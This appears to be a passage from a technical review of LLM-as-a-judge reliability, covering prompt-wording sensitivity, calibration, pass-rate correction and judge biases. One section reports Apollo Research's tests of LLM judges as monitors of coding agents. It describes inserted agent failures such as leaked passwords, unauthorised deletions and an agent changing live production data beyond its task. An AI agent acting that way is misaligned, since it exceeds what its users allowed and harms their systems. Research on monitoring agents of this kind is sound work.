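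This is because two raters with only two possible answers often agree by luck. Suppose a judge ignores the text and answers Yes at random 80% of the time. It would give the same answer under all five wordings on 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 33% of items, slightly more often than the real judges did. A judge that picks at random from five scores would give the same score every time on only 0.2% of items.

Subasic and colleagues nevertheless recommend using a single prompt for yes/no tasks, because the original prompt matched the majority of the five prompts on 94.7% of items. This figure is also raw, and the random judge above would match the majority on 81% of items, so 94.7% is weaker evidence of stability than it looks.

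### Whether people and judges faced the same test

A rating of 76 out of 100 for equivalence is consistent with real differences between the prompts, which are clearest in the prompts for overall quality. One tells the judge to consider accuracy and completeness, and another clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. An accurate but confusing answer deserves a higher score under the first prompt than under the second, so a good judge should change its score. Part of the instability on this task is therefore not a fault.

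Some of the other differences between prompts are subtler. A reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, and the Prompt Lottery study suggests in an appendix that the longer question sets a higher bar. In three of the summarisation tasks, one of the five prompts includes a reference summary that the others lack.

However, differences in what the judges were told to assess cannot explain all the results. The study's best evidence that wording alone matters comes from the correctness and content-match tasks. The correctness prompts list the same requirements in different words, yet the judges averaged only 0.47. The content-match prompts all have the judge rate how much of a reference answer's information a response conveys. They differ mainly in whether they describe every point on the scale or only the two ends, yet the judges averaged 0.39.

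Content match also offers the fairest comparison with people, because the prompts that the paper labels for its user study ask the same question. On this task, people score 0.80 and judges score 0.39, which is still a large gap. But the paper describes the human figures as "normalized to 0–1" without explaining how. If the normalization rescaled kappa from its full range of −1 to 1, a human score of 0.80 would correspond to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, and the gap would shrink by about half.

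The user study's design could bias the comparison in either direction. The human score includes ordinary disagreement between different people, while each judge is compared with itself, which should favour the judges. The researchers prevented annotators from seeing the same item twice in a row under different instructions, but someone who saw it again later might have remembered the earlier score. That would favour the humans, since a model could not remember its score between separate calls.

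The paper also cites earlier research as evidence that people are robust to rewording, including a reported fall in kappa from 0.81 to 0.72 after annotation guidelines were paraphrased. The source cited for that fall, Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek (2014), *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German*, describes no such test. In that study, one group of annotators marked names in German sentences with an average kappa of 0.63. A new group reached 0.74 after the researchers clarified the guidelines and added examples. This shows that agreement can be higher with better instructions, but it doesn't show how people respond to paraphrased ones.

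Other research suggests that people are less robust than this citation implies. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites decades of work on questionnaires in which equivalent questions drew different answers. In the paper's own test of a language model, replacing words with synonyms moved the model's annotations by only 3 percentage points, which could be chance, but rearranging the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points compared with the other versions.

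People and models may also struggle with the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when human coders disagreed about a text, models often changed their labels for it between prompts, although the pattern varied by model. Some verdicts may therefore change because the item has no clearly right answer.

### Separating a new wording from a new task

A better design measures the effect of deliberately changing the task as well as the effect of paraphrasing it. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for six contested concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. Three models labelled the same texts under competing published definitions and under paraphrases of a single definition.

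For example, one definition of a protest requires at least three participants, and another requires at least 50. When about a dozen people gathered outside a high school, all three models correctly counted the gathering as a protest under the first definition but not the second.

Changing the definition altered between 2.9% and 61.0% of labels, depending on the concept and model. Paraphrasing altered between 1.4% and 22.2%. For every concept and model, changing the definition altered more labels than paraphrasing did, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0. The 22.2% is an outlier because Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label to every text in whole batches of up to 50. The next highest figure for paraphrasing is 15.2%.

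These are raw percentages, so they cannot be compared directly with the kappas from Upwork. But they provide a scale for judging a paraphrase effect, which the Prompt Lottery study lacks. That study had no deliberate change of task for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the judges were too sensitive to small differences in meaning or did not respond to meaning at all.

### Similar prompts with different verdicts

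Subasic and colleagues found that prompts closer in meaning did not produce closer verdicts. The correlation between embedding similarity and agreement was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that the judges respond to superficial features of the wording.

That conclusion goes too far, because nearly all the prompts had similarities between 0.92 and 0.95. With so little variation, even a strong relationship would be hard to detect. The prompts also had similar embeddings even though some of them named different criteria. Still, the result shows that a high embedding similarity does not prove that two judge prompts are interchangeable.

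The researchers compared prompt features such as role descriptions, length and the layout of the criteria, and none consistently raised agreement between models. On the three datasets with public human scores, one paraphrase correlated best with those scores on two and another on the third, but neither beat the original prompt's correlation by more than 0.02. Rephrasing the prompt therefore changed individual grades a great deal but barely changed overall agreement with humans.

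### When rewording changes the ranking

A developer choosing between models may care more about their ranking than their scores. To test whether the wording affects the ranking, the researchers used a fixed judge to grade responses from GPT-4o, GPT-oss, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus under all five wordings. They used 100 items per task and averaged the results over three samples.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they order half the pairs differently.

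| Task | Kendall's tau | Changes of top model, of 4 | Rank changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 1 | 10% |
| Overall quality, persona chats | 0.80 | 2 | 10% |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 2 | 40% |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 3 | 43.3% |

On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and Qwen from first to fourth. On DailyDialog, the ranking never changed. (The SummEval row is puzzling, because a tau of 0.64 implies that about 18% of pairs swapped, not 40%.)

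Correctness had the least stable ranking despite fairly high agreement on individual scores, probably because the four models were nearly tied. If two models average 4.60 and 4.62 over 100 answers, raising three of the first model's scores by one point puts it ahead. On an open-ended task, a strict wording might lower every model's scores without changing their order, much as Zhang found with most of the rankings on HarmBench.

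The test did not measure how often rankings change when the same prompts are rerun. Scores varied little between identical runs, but even that variation could reorder models this close together. The SQuAD result is therefore better evidence that small leads are unreliable than that rewording a prompt can make a clearly better model lose.

These reversals differ from those found by rewording the questions given to the tested models. Mamaev and colleagues cite Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), who found that some paraphrases produced negatively correlated rankings on 15 of 25 tasks. Hua and colleagues found steadier rankings with an LLM judge, but they kept the judge's instructions fixed, so their result does not apply to the reversals at Upwork.

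### Combining several prompts

The remedy that Subasic and colleagues propose is to run several wordings and combine the scores. Simply averaging all five raised the correlation with human scores on each of the three datasets:

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of five | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score given by at least three of five | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
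| The same, with the average as a fallback | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The researchers favour the third method, which they call plurality. But it gives a score only when at least three wordings agree, which happened for just 58.7% of items on scored tasks. Leaving out the hardest items would make almost any judge look better. When the average was used for the items plurality left unscored, the method did worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. Plain averaging is safer for a developer who needs a score for every response.

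Running five wordings costs five times as much as running one, so the researchers also designed a cheaper procedure:

1. The judge grades the response with the original prompt.
2. A small language model, DeBERTa, predicts whether that score will match the consensus of all five wordings.
3. If DeBERTa predicts a match, the score stands. Otherwise, the judge runs more wordings until three agree or it has used all five.

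They estimate the cost from the scored tasks. Three calls were enough for a consensus on 37.7% of items, and the other 62.3% needed all five or never reached one. Without DeBERTa, the average is:

0.377 × 3 + 0.623 × 5 = 4.25 calls

They then assume that DeBERTa lets 69.4% of items through after one call:

0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 4.25 = 1.99 calls

By this estimate, the procedure costs about twice as much as a single call and 60% less than five calls. It reproduces 86% of the decisions made with all five wordings.

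The second calculation contains a mistake. The 69.4% is the share of *stable* items that DeBERTa recognises, not the share of all items. On scored tasks, the first score matched the consensus on only 44% of items. DeBERTa also wrongly lets through about 15% of the rest. If those rates hold for scored tasks, the share that stops after one call is:

0.44 × 0.694 + 0.56 × 0.149 = 0.39

The procedure then averages 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 4.25, or about three calls. It still saves money, but the saving is closer to 40% than 60%.

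The 86% also measures agreement with the five-wording consensus, not with people. If all five prompts lead the judge to the same mistake, the consensus will contain it too. The researchers report that varying the wording gave more reliable results than varying the judge model, but they did not compare it with spending the same money on repeating one prompt. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a judge that scores each response eight times with the same prompt and averages the scores. The temperature must be above zero, or the eight scores would be almost identical.

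Combining prompts does not always improve accuracy. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested four-call votes, which used two prompt wordings and showed the two responses in both orders for each. Judging by their figures, these votes were about 2.5 percentage points less accurate on average than a single call, over eight settings on 120 new items. A major reason was that some settings counted a tied vote as no answer. Developers who combine prompts therefore have to decide in advance how to handle ties.

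### What is known about newer judges

Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 on 400 examples, using five prompts per task, to check whether the problem persists in newer models. Agreement between the two models' verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.82 on objective tasks, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries. The researchers take this as evidence that the prompt lottery is a universal property of LLM judges.

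The comparison cannot support that claim, because it measures agreement between two models, not the consistency of either one across wordings. GPT-5.1 could give each summary the same score under all five prompts and still disagree with GPT-4o because one model is stricter. The two could also agree closely while both changed their scores with the wording.

Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence from two 2026 models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They tested 48 wordings at several temperatures and repeated calls to separate the effect of wording from noise. Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 cut disagreement between identical calls from 35% to 0.6%, but raised the effect of wording nearly fivefold. Switching to another wording lowered agreement by about one percentage point at a temperature of 1 and about five and a half points at 0.

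A low temperature turns a slight preference into a fixed verdict. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a judge picks response A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At a temperature of 0.2, those shares become 88% and 12%. At zero, the judge always picks A under the first wording and B under the second. The near-zero temperature in the Prompt Lottery study would therefore have made the effect of wording easier to see, and a developer who lowers the temperature to get repeatable verdicts may become more dependent on the exact prompt.

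Results for other recent judges vary. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 234 items with five prompts. The judge's kappa with human labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the prompts, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals, and the paper calls the judge stable. But verdicts on individual items can still differ between prompts that have similar agreement with people, as the Upwork results show.

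For Claude Sonnet 5, Mamaev and colleagues also measured how often labels changed when they repeated the same prompt. On protest texts, a paraphrase changed 12.0% of labels and an exact repeat changed 5.0%. On assassination texts, the figures were 12.1% and 12.2%, so rewording had no visible effect beyond noise. These baselines are rough because the repeats covered only 182 labels.

A prompt that worked with one version of a judge can also fail with a newer one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an updated Mistral model that gave nearly the same score to all 48 test items under the original prompt, at every temperature tried. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the differences between the items' scores. A developer who changed only the model could have mistaken the nearly uniform scores for a change in response quality.

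## Calibration of judges' scores

A judge can give the same score under every layout and wording and still use its scale wrongly, for example by giving a 4 to every essay that deserves a 3. Calibration is the agreement between a judge's output and what that output is supposed to mean, but researchers use the word in three ways. A judge's scores are calibrated if the responses that get a 4 are the ones the rubric describes under 4. Its stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers also use "calibration" to mean correcting a judge's reported pass rate with human labels, which doesn't change the individual verdicts.

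### Responses written to match each score

Testing a six-point scale requires examples of every level, and a small dataset may have few at the extremes. RAND's harness includes a test called synthetic ordinal, which generates more examples. Dev and colleagues describe a generator model that writes a new response based on a target score and some real examples at that level. A validator model then scores it. If the score matches the target, the response joins the test set with the target as its "true" score. Otherwise the generator tries again at a higher temperature, until it succeeds or reaches a maximum set by the user. According to RAND, the test shows whether a judge can tell adjacent levels apart.

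For the PERSUADE essays, GPT-4o mini was the generator and Gemini 3 Pro the validator. The table compares the judges' results on the synthetic essays with their average error on the unedited student essays, which have human scores. The errors come directly from the paper, and each judge's match rate is calculated from averages in the paper.

| Judge | Exact matches, synthetic essays | Mean absolute error, synthetic essays | Mean absolute error, student essays |
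|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71% | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 0.48 | 0.90 |

These percentages fit a set of 31 or 32 essays. GPT-4o missed seven of 31, and its errors add up to seven points, so every miss was by one point. Llama and Gemini also missed by one point each time, and Claude's 13 misses add up to only 15 points. Judged by this test alone, all four models use the scale well.

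On the student essays, GPT-4o and Llama, which did best on the synthetic essays, had the largest errors against human scores, and Gemini had the smallest. The samples are small, but the test's design could easily produce this reversal, because the "true" score of a synthetic essay is only another model's judgment. If the validator scores essays one point higher than trained human graders do, a judge that also scores one point higher gets a perfect result, and a judge that agrees with the humans is marked wrong on every essay.

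As with the edited agent transcripts, validation filters out hard items. The validator is most likely to reject essays on the border between scores of 3 and 4, where judges are also most likely to make mistakes, so the remaining essays are probably easier to score than real ones.

Retrying can fill the test set with the validator's mistakes. Suppose the generator, when asked for a 6, writes a real 6 in 10% of attempts and a 5 in the rest, and the validator accepts 90% of the real 6s but also 20% of the 5s. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts nine real 6s and 18 essays that deserve a 5, so two-thirds of the accepted essays have the wrong label.

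Another RAND project, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), used expert human grades instead. It compared ways of prompting judges on four expert-graded benchmarks, including PERSUADE. Methods that refined or optimised the prompt did worse than a single plain rubric, often because they overfitted to synthetic validation data. A judge that improves on synthetic responses may therefore get no better at grading real ones, and the paper advises developers to check their judges against domain experts before using them.

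### Harsh and mild judges of coding agents

The level of a score matters most when it triggers an action, such as human review of every case scored 7 or more. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as judges for this use. Apollo, an AI safety company, had a language model insert failures, such as a leaked password or an unauthorised deletion, into records of real coding sessions. This produced 2,904 agent transcripts ("trajectories"). Each judge was told which kind of failure to look for and rated its severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic).

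Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score harshly, often treating a violation as a production emergency whatever the context. Claude models were milder and usually identified the violation but discounted it if the work looked local or internal. Apollo gives the scores for two examples. In one, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

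| Judge | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would send both cases to a reviewer, Opus 4.8 would send neither, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would send only the serious one. Lowering the threshold to 5 would make Opus 4.8 send only the serious case, but no threshold can separate the two cases for GPT-5.5, which gave them the same score. A team that replaces its judge and keeps the old threshold could therefore see its alerts multiply or disappear with no change in the agents' behaviour.

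Choosing a new threshold for each judge helps if the judge is too harsh or too lenient by a constant amount. Apollo also found errors that were not constant. Some judges scored minor failures too high and serious ones too low, and the same judge's average error could differ by up to 0.9 points between kinds of failure. A single threshold for every kind of failure would be stricter on some than on others.

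Calibration doesn't matter if a team only wants to review the 50 worst trajectories, since that depends on how the judge ranks them. Opus 4.8 was the best single judge at ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores.

### Averaging different models

Apollo Research also found that averaging scores from different models beat averaging repeated scores from one. Some algebra shows why. Suppose a judge's score is the right score plus a constant bias *b* and random noise with variance σ². For the average of *n* runs:

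expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Two different judges can also cancel part of each other's bias. If their biases are b₁ and b₂ and their noise is independent and of the same size:

expected squared error = ((b₁ + b₂)/2)² + σ²/2

If a judge scores one point too high and has a noise variance of 0.25, its expected squared error is 1.25 for one run and 1.125 for the average of two. Averaging one of its runs with one from an equally noisy judge that scores one point too low reduces the error to 0.125.

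A second judge helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first on the same trajectories. If two judges' errors have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by (1 + r)/2. Apollo found correlations of up to 0.78 between models of the same family. At 0.78, averaging would remove only 11% of the variance, compared with 50% for uncorrelated errors.

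Combining the strongest judges produced only small gains. The best trio raised the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.92, but Apollo chose and tested the trio on the same data, which favours it. The larger benefit is lower cost, because the average of two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one.

The reference scores may also favour averages. They come from a pipeline in which several models scored, reviewed and corrected each trajectory, knowing which failure Apollo had inserted. An average of several models' scores may resemble the pipeline's scores partly because both combine several models' opinions. Apollo acknowledges this circularity, and adjusted the pipeline until it matched the researchers' judgment in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. This is a better check than RAND's single validator, although the people who checked the pipeline had also built it.

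### Stated confidence

Some judges give a confidence with each verdict, so a developer can accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

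Here nᵢ is the number of verdicts in bin i and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 10 points.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports calibration results for 490 pairs of responses. When the judge gave response A at least an 80% chance of being better, its estimates averaged 88%, but A won 76% of the time. The paper also measures confidence by the probability the judge assigned to the token for its answer. In the top bin, that probability averaged 98%, but A won only 61% of the time.

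Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to judge 350 pairs from JudgeBench and state their confidence. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 39 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20 | 74 |

If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have been about 89%. Tian and colleagues also ran each judge ten times per pair and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. GPT-4o's ECE was even higher with this method, at 47 points, so its agreement across runs was a worse guide to correctness than its stated confidence.

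The accuracies in this study are oddly low. Mistral Nemo scored 20%, when guessing between two responses would be right half the time. Norman and colleagues measured 67% for GPT-4o on the same benchmark. The scoring may have counted ties or other unusable verdicts as errors, which would also inflate the ECE.

Newer judges are much better calibrated. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports an ECE of 5.6 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 7.5 for GPT-5.6, 3.8 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 8.7 for Claude Opus 5.5. Several decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, had lower errors, down to 1.9 points for Jev 1.14. These figures pool several benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with those of Tian and colleagues.

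Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of these judges, with 95% on JudgeBench and 91% on LLMBar, but it had the highest ECE of the four that write text. It was probably too cautious at times, not just overconfident, because an equally accurate judge that always claimed to be certain would have an ECE of only about 7 points on the two benchmarks combined.

A low ECE also doesn't show that a judge's confidence can separate its correct verdicts from its mistakes. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the share of a judge's errors made with at least 90% confidence, which is the share that would get through if every verdict at that level were accepted. For GPT-6 Astra, it was 41% on RewardBench, which tests ordinary preferences,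 and 25% on JudgeBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 53% on RewardBench and 68% on JudgeBench.

### Confidence on a different task

A judge with reliable confidence on one task can be badly overconfident on another. Li and colleagues asked three judges to detect false statements in 200 general responses, with no reference text to check them against. The judges were right on 54% to 56%, little better than chance, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. Some of the gap may come from wrong labels in the HaluEval dataset, which the test used. When a person rechecked 240 of HaluEval's short answers, only four of the 32 errors originally counted against GPT-6 remained.

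Developers can adjust a judge's confidence with temperature scaling, which is unrelated to the temperature that controls random word choice. It converts the confidence to log-odds and divides them by a constant T, chosen to fit labelled examples. Li and colleagues fitted T separately on three tasks for JEV, an earlier version of the Jev decision model. The best value was 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval. These values would change a stated confidence of 90% to about 97%, 74% and 62% respectively, so a value fitted on one task could make the probabilities less accurate on another. Even on new examples from the same task, the adjustment improved the probabilities only for HaluEval and made them slightly worse for the other two.

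Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such transfers systematically. Their main experiment used eight small judges on eight tasks, from arithmetic to summaries, and started from an average ECE of 39 points. They also tried Platt scaling, which fits two constants instead of one. Each figure below is the share of transfers in which the adjustment made the probabilities worse:

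| Method | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 34% and 9%, but those results differ in both the method and the source of the labels. When temperature scaling was used in both cases, labels from the new task reduced the harm only from 13% to 9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The simpler method seems to account for much of the benefit. Still, 16 labels take little work to collect, and with them the average ECE fell to 25 points, the lowest of any method tested. That is too high for a developer to take a judge's stated 90% confidence at face value.

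### Correcting a pass rate

Many evaluations need only an overall rate, such as the share of responses that pass. The correction given earlier for harm rates works for pass rates too. Researchers usually write it with the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly passing responses that it passes, and its specificity, the share of truly failing responses that it fails. These are one minus the false negative rate and one minus the false positive rate, so the true pass rate θ is:

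θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 62% of system A's responses and 55% of system B's. The corrected rates are:

A: (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.60

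B: (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.50

The judge overestimated both systems' pass rates and shrank the gap between them from 10 points to 7. With these error rates, it overestimates any true pass rate below two-thirds and underestimates any above it.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

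variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n responses. The sensitivity, q₁, is measured on m₁ responses that people passed, and the specificity, q₀, on m₀ responses that people failed. With 1,000 judged responses, and labelled sets of 100 passed and 100 failed responses, system A's rate is 60% plus or minus 8 points. Ignoring the correction would have given a misleading margin of 3 points.

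If people graded 200 of A's responses without a judge, the margin would be 7 points, so the judge would have added nothing. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited judged responses and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85% for a judge to help, and even then the advantage depends on the true pass rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task for it. The correction is more attractive when a tester can reuse one set of labels for many systems, but it is also most likely to go wrong then.

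### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine a judge with human labels does not need the two error rates. Prediction-powered inference measures how far the judge is off on average in a random sample of the responses, then applies that difference to all of them:

estimate = judge's average on all responses + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge passes 62% of 10,000 responses. In a labelled sample of 200, the judge passes 64% and people pass 61%. The judge's pass rate in the sample is 3 points higher than the human rate, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 3 = 59%. The method also works for numerical scores. When the judge follows the human scores more closely, the differences between the two vary less and the estimate is more precise. A common refinement gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge has little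 influence on the estimate.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted the method to search results at Amazon, to estimate what share of the top four products was relevant to a query. In tests on a public dataset, an estimate from 30 human-labelled queries had a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding judgments by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to about 3.5, roughly the same as using 48 human-labelled queries. The improvement is uncertain because it comes from 50 random samples of the labelled data. It also disappeared with 60,000 judged queries instead of 300 or 3,000, although more judged data should not make the estimate less precise.

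The practical test in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) was more encouraging, because 100 human labels and two hours of expert time were enough to pick the best of three versions of the search system. A live experiment with customers confirmed the choice, and daily sales rose by about 4%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to ranking language models from human and judge comparisons.

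Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled responses are typical of those being evaluated. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works if the pass rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

For example, suppose the judge above scores a labelled set with a true pass rate of 50%. It passes 55%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 5 points from later results. If the system then improves to a true pass rate of 90%, the judge passes 83%. Prediction-powered inference lowers this to 78%, further from the true rate, while the other correction gives 90%.

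### When the correction fails

The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has to exclude. A judge with these rates passes good and bad responses equally often, so its verdicts give no information about quality. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors.

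Even with a better judge, corrected rates can be unreliable when the event is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. On a labelled set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. If it had called 5% of some group of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2% with the measured specificity of 96.8%, but nearly 5% with a specificity of 99%, which 94 examples are too few to rule out.

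A judge with low sensitivity may report no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a company's customer transactions. If 5% of conversations fail and a judge catches a fifth of those, it flags 1% of conversations. In a sample of 100, it has a 37% chance of flagging none, in which case a correction cannot recover the true rate.

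Correction fails most seriously when a judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. Suppose the judge above has its usual sensitivity of 0.9 for system A but only 0.7 for system B, perhaps because it penalizes B's style. B's observed rate of 55% then corresponds to a true rate of (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 70%. B is 10 points better than A, but using A's sensitivity to correct both scores makes B look 10 points worse.

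Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions. Two judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. The answer key gave the true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

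| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected separately for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with Mistral's error rates on Qwen therefore made an already wrong result much worse, and the confidence interval of −49 to −19 points did not reveal the problem. Correcting each model separately removed this false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points because Mistral's sensitivity and specificity for Gemma added up to only 1.09.

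Only prediction-powered inference, with labels for both models, put Gemma ahead, but its estimates were about three times too large. The two estimates used the same split between labelled and unlabelled questions, so one unlucky split could explain both.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, before sharing a correction between systems. A shared correction can mislead even when this check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the sum of Mistral's sensitivity and specificity did not differ clearly between Gemma and Qwen, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded a tie. A tester who wants to compare two systems therefore needs labelled responses from both.

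## Biases that invariance tests cannot detect

The biology questions had an answer key, so Fiedler could see that Mistral Large treated Gemma and Qwen differently. A test that only added blank lines to the responses would have missed this. Such tests compare a judge's verdict with its own earlier verdict, and a bias that affects both equally produces no difference between them.

### A bonus for the judge's own family

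Suppose a judge gives extra points to models of its own family, as a Gemini judge might do for other Gemini models. A simple formula for its score is:

score = quality + b × F + noise

Here b is the size of the bonus, and F is 1 if the response's author belongs to the judge's family and 0 if not. Adding blank lines changes neither the quality nor the author, so:

score after the edit − score before it = difference in noise

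The bonus has cancelled out. But it remains when the judge compares model A, from its own family, with an unrelated model B:

A's score − B's score = (A's quality − B's quality) + b + difference in noise

On average, the judge will put A first whenever the bonus is larger than B's true lead.

For example, suppose two models each answer five questions, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 5. Model A's answers deserve 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, and model B's deserve 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4. The judge adds one point to each of A's answers and makes no other mistakes:

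| | Deserved average | Judge's average | Judge's average after a format change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (judge's family) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Model B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

All ten scores stay the same after the format change, so the judge passes every format test but still ranks the two models wrongly. It would also pass a test with exact repeats. A discriminative test would not expose the bonus either. If a tester spoils one of A's better answers so that it deserves a 1, the judge's score falls from 5 to 2, and the judge appears to have detected the damage.

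Human scores can expose the bonus if the test set contains answers from both families and the tester compares the judge's errors by author. This judge scores all of A's answers one point too high and all of B's correctly. It would look merely lenient on a test set of only A's answers and perfect on one of only B's.

The cancellation is less certain for response paraphrase, because a judge might recognise its own family by its style. A's answers could lose the bonus if an unrelated model rewords them, and B's answers could gain it if a model from the judge's family rewords them. The test would then record a change, but the tester would probably attribute it to the wording.

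### A judge that always picks the first response

The same tests can miss position bias in pairwise comparisons. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 100 questions and always lists the old model's response first. The new model is better on 70 questions, but the judge always picks the first response, so the old model wins 100 to 0.

If the developer reformats the responses, rewords the judge's instructions or runs everything again, all 100 verdicts stay the same, so the judge looks perfectly reliable. But if the developer had swapped the order of the responses, the new model would have won 100 to 0. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in two real judges, whose verdicts were highly repeatable despite a strong position bias.

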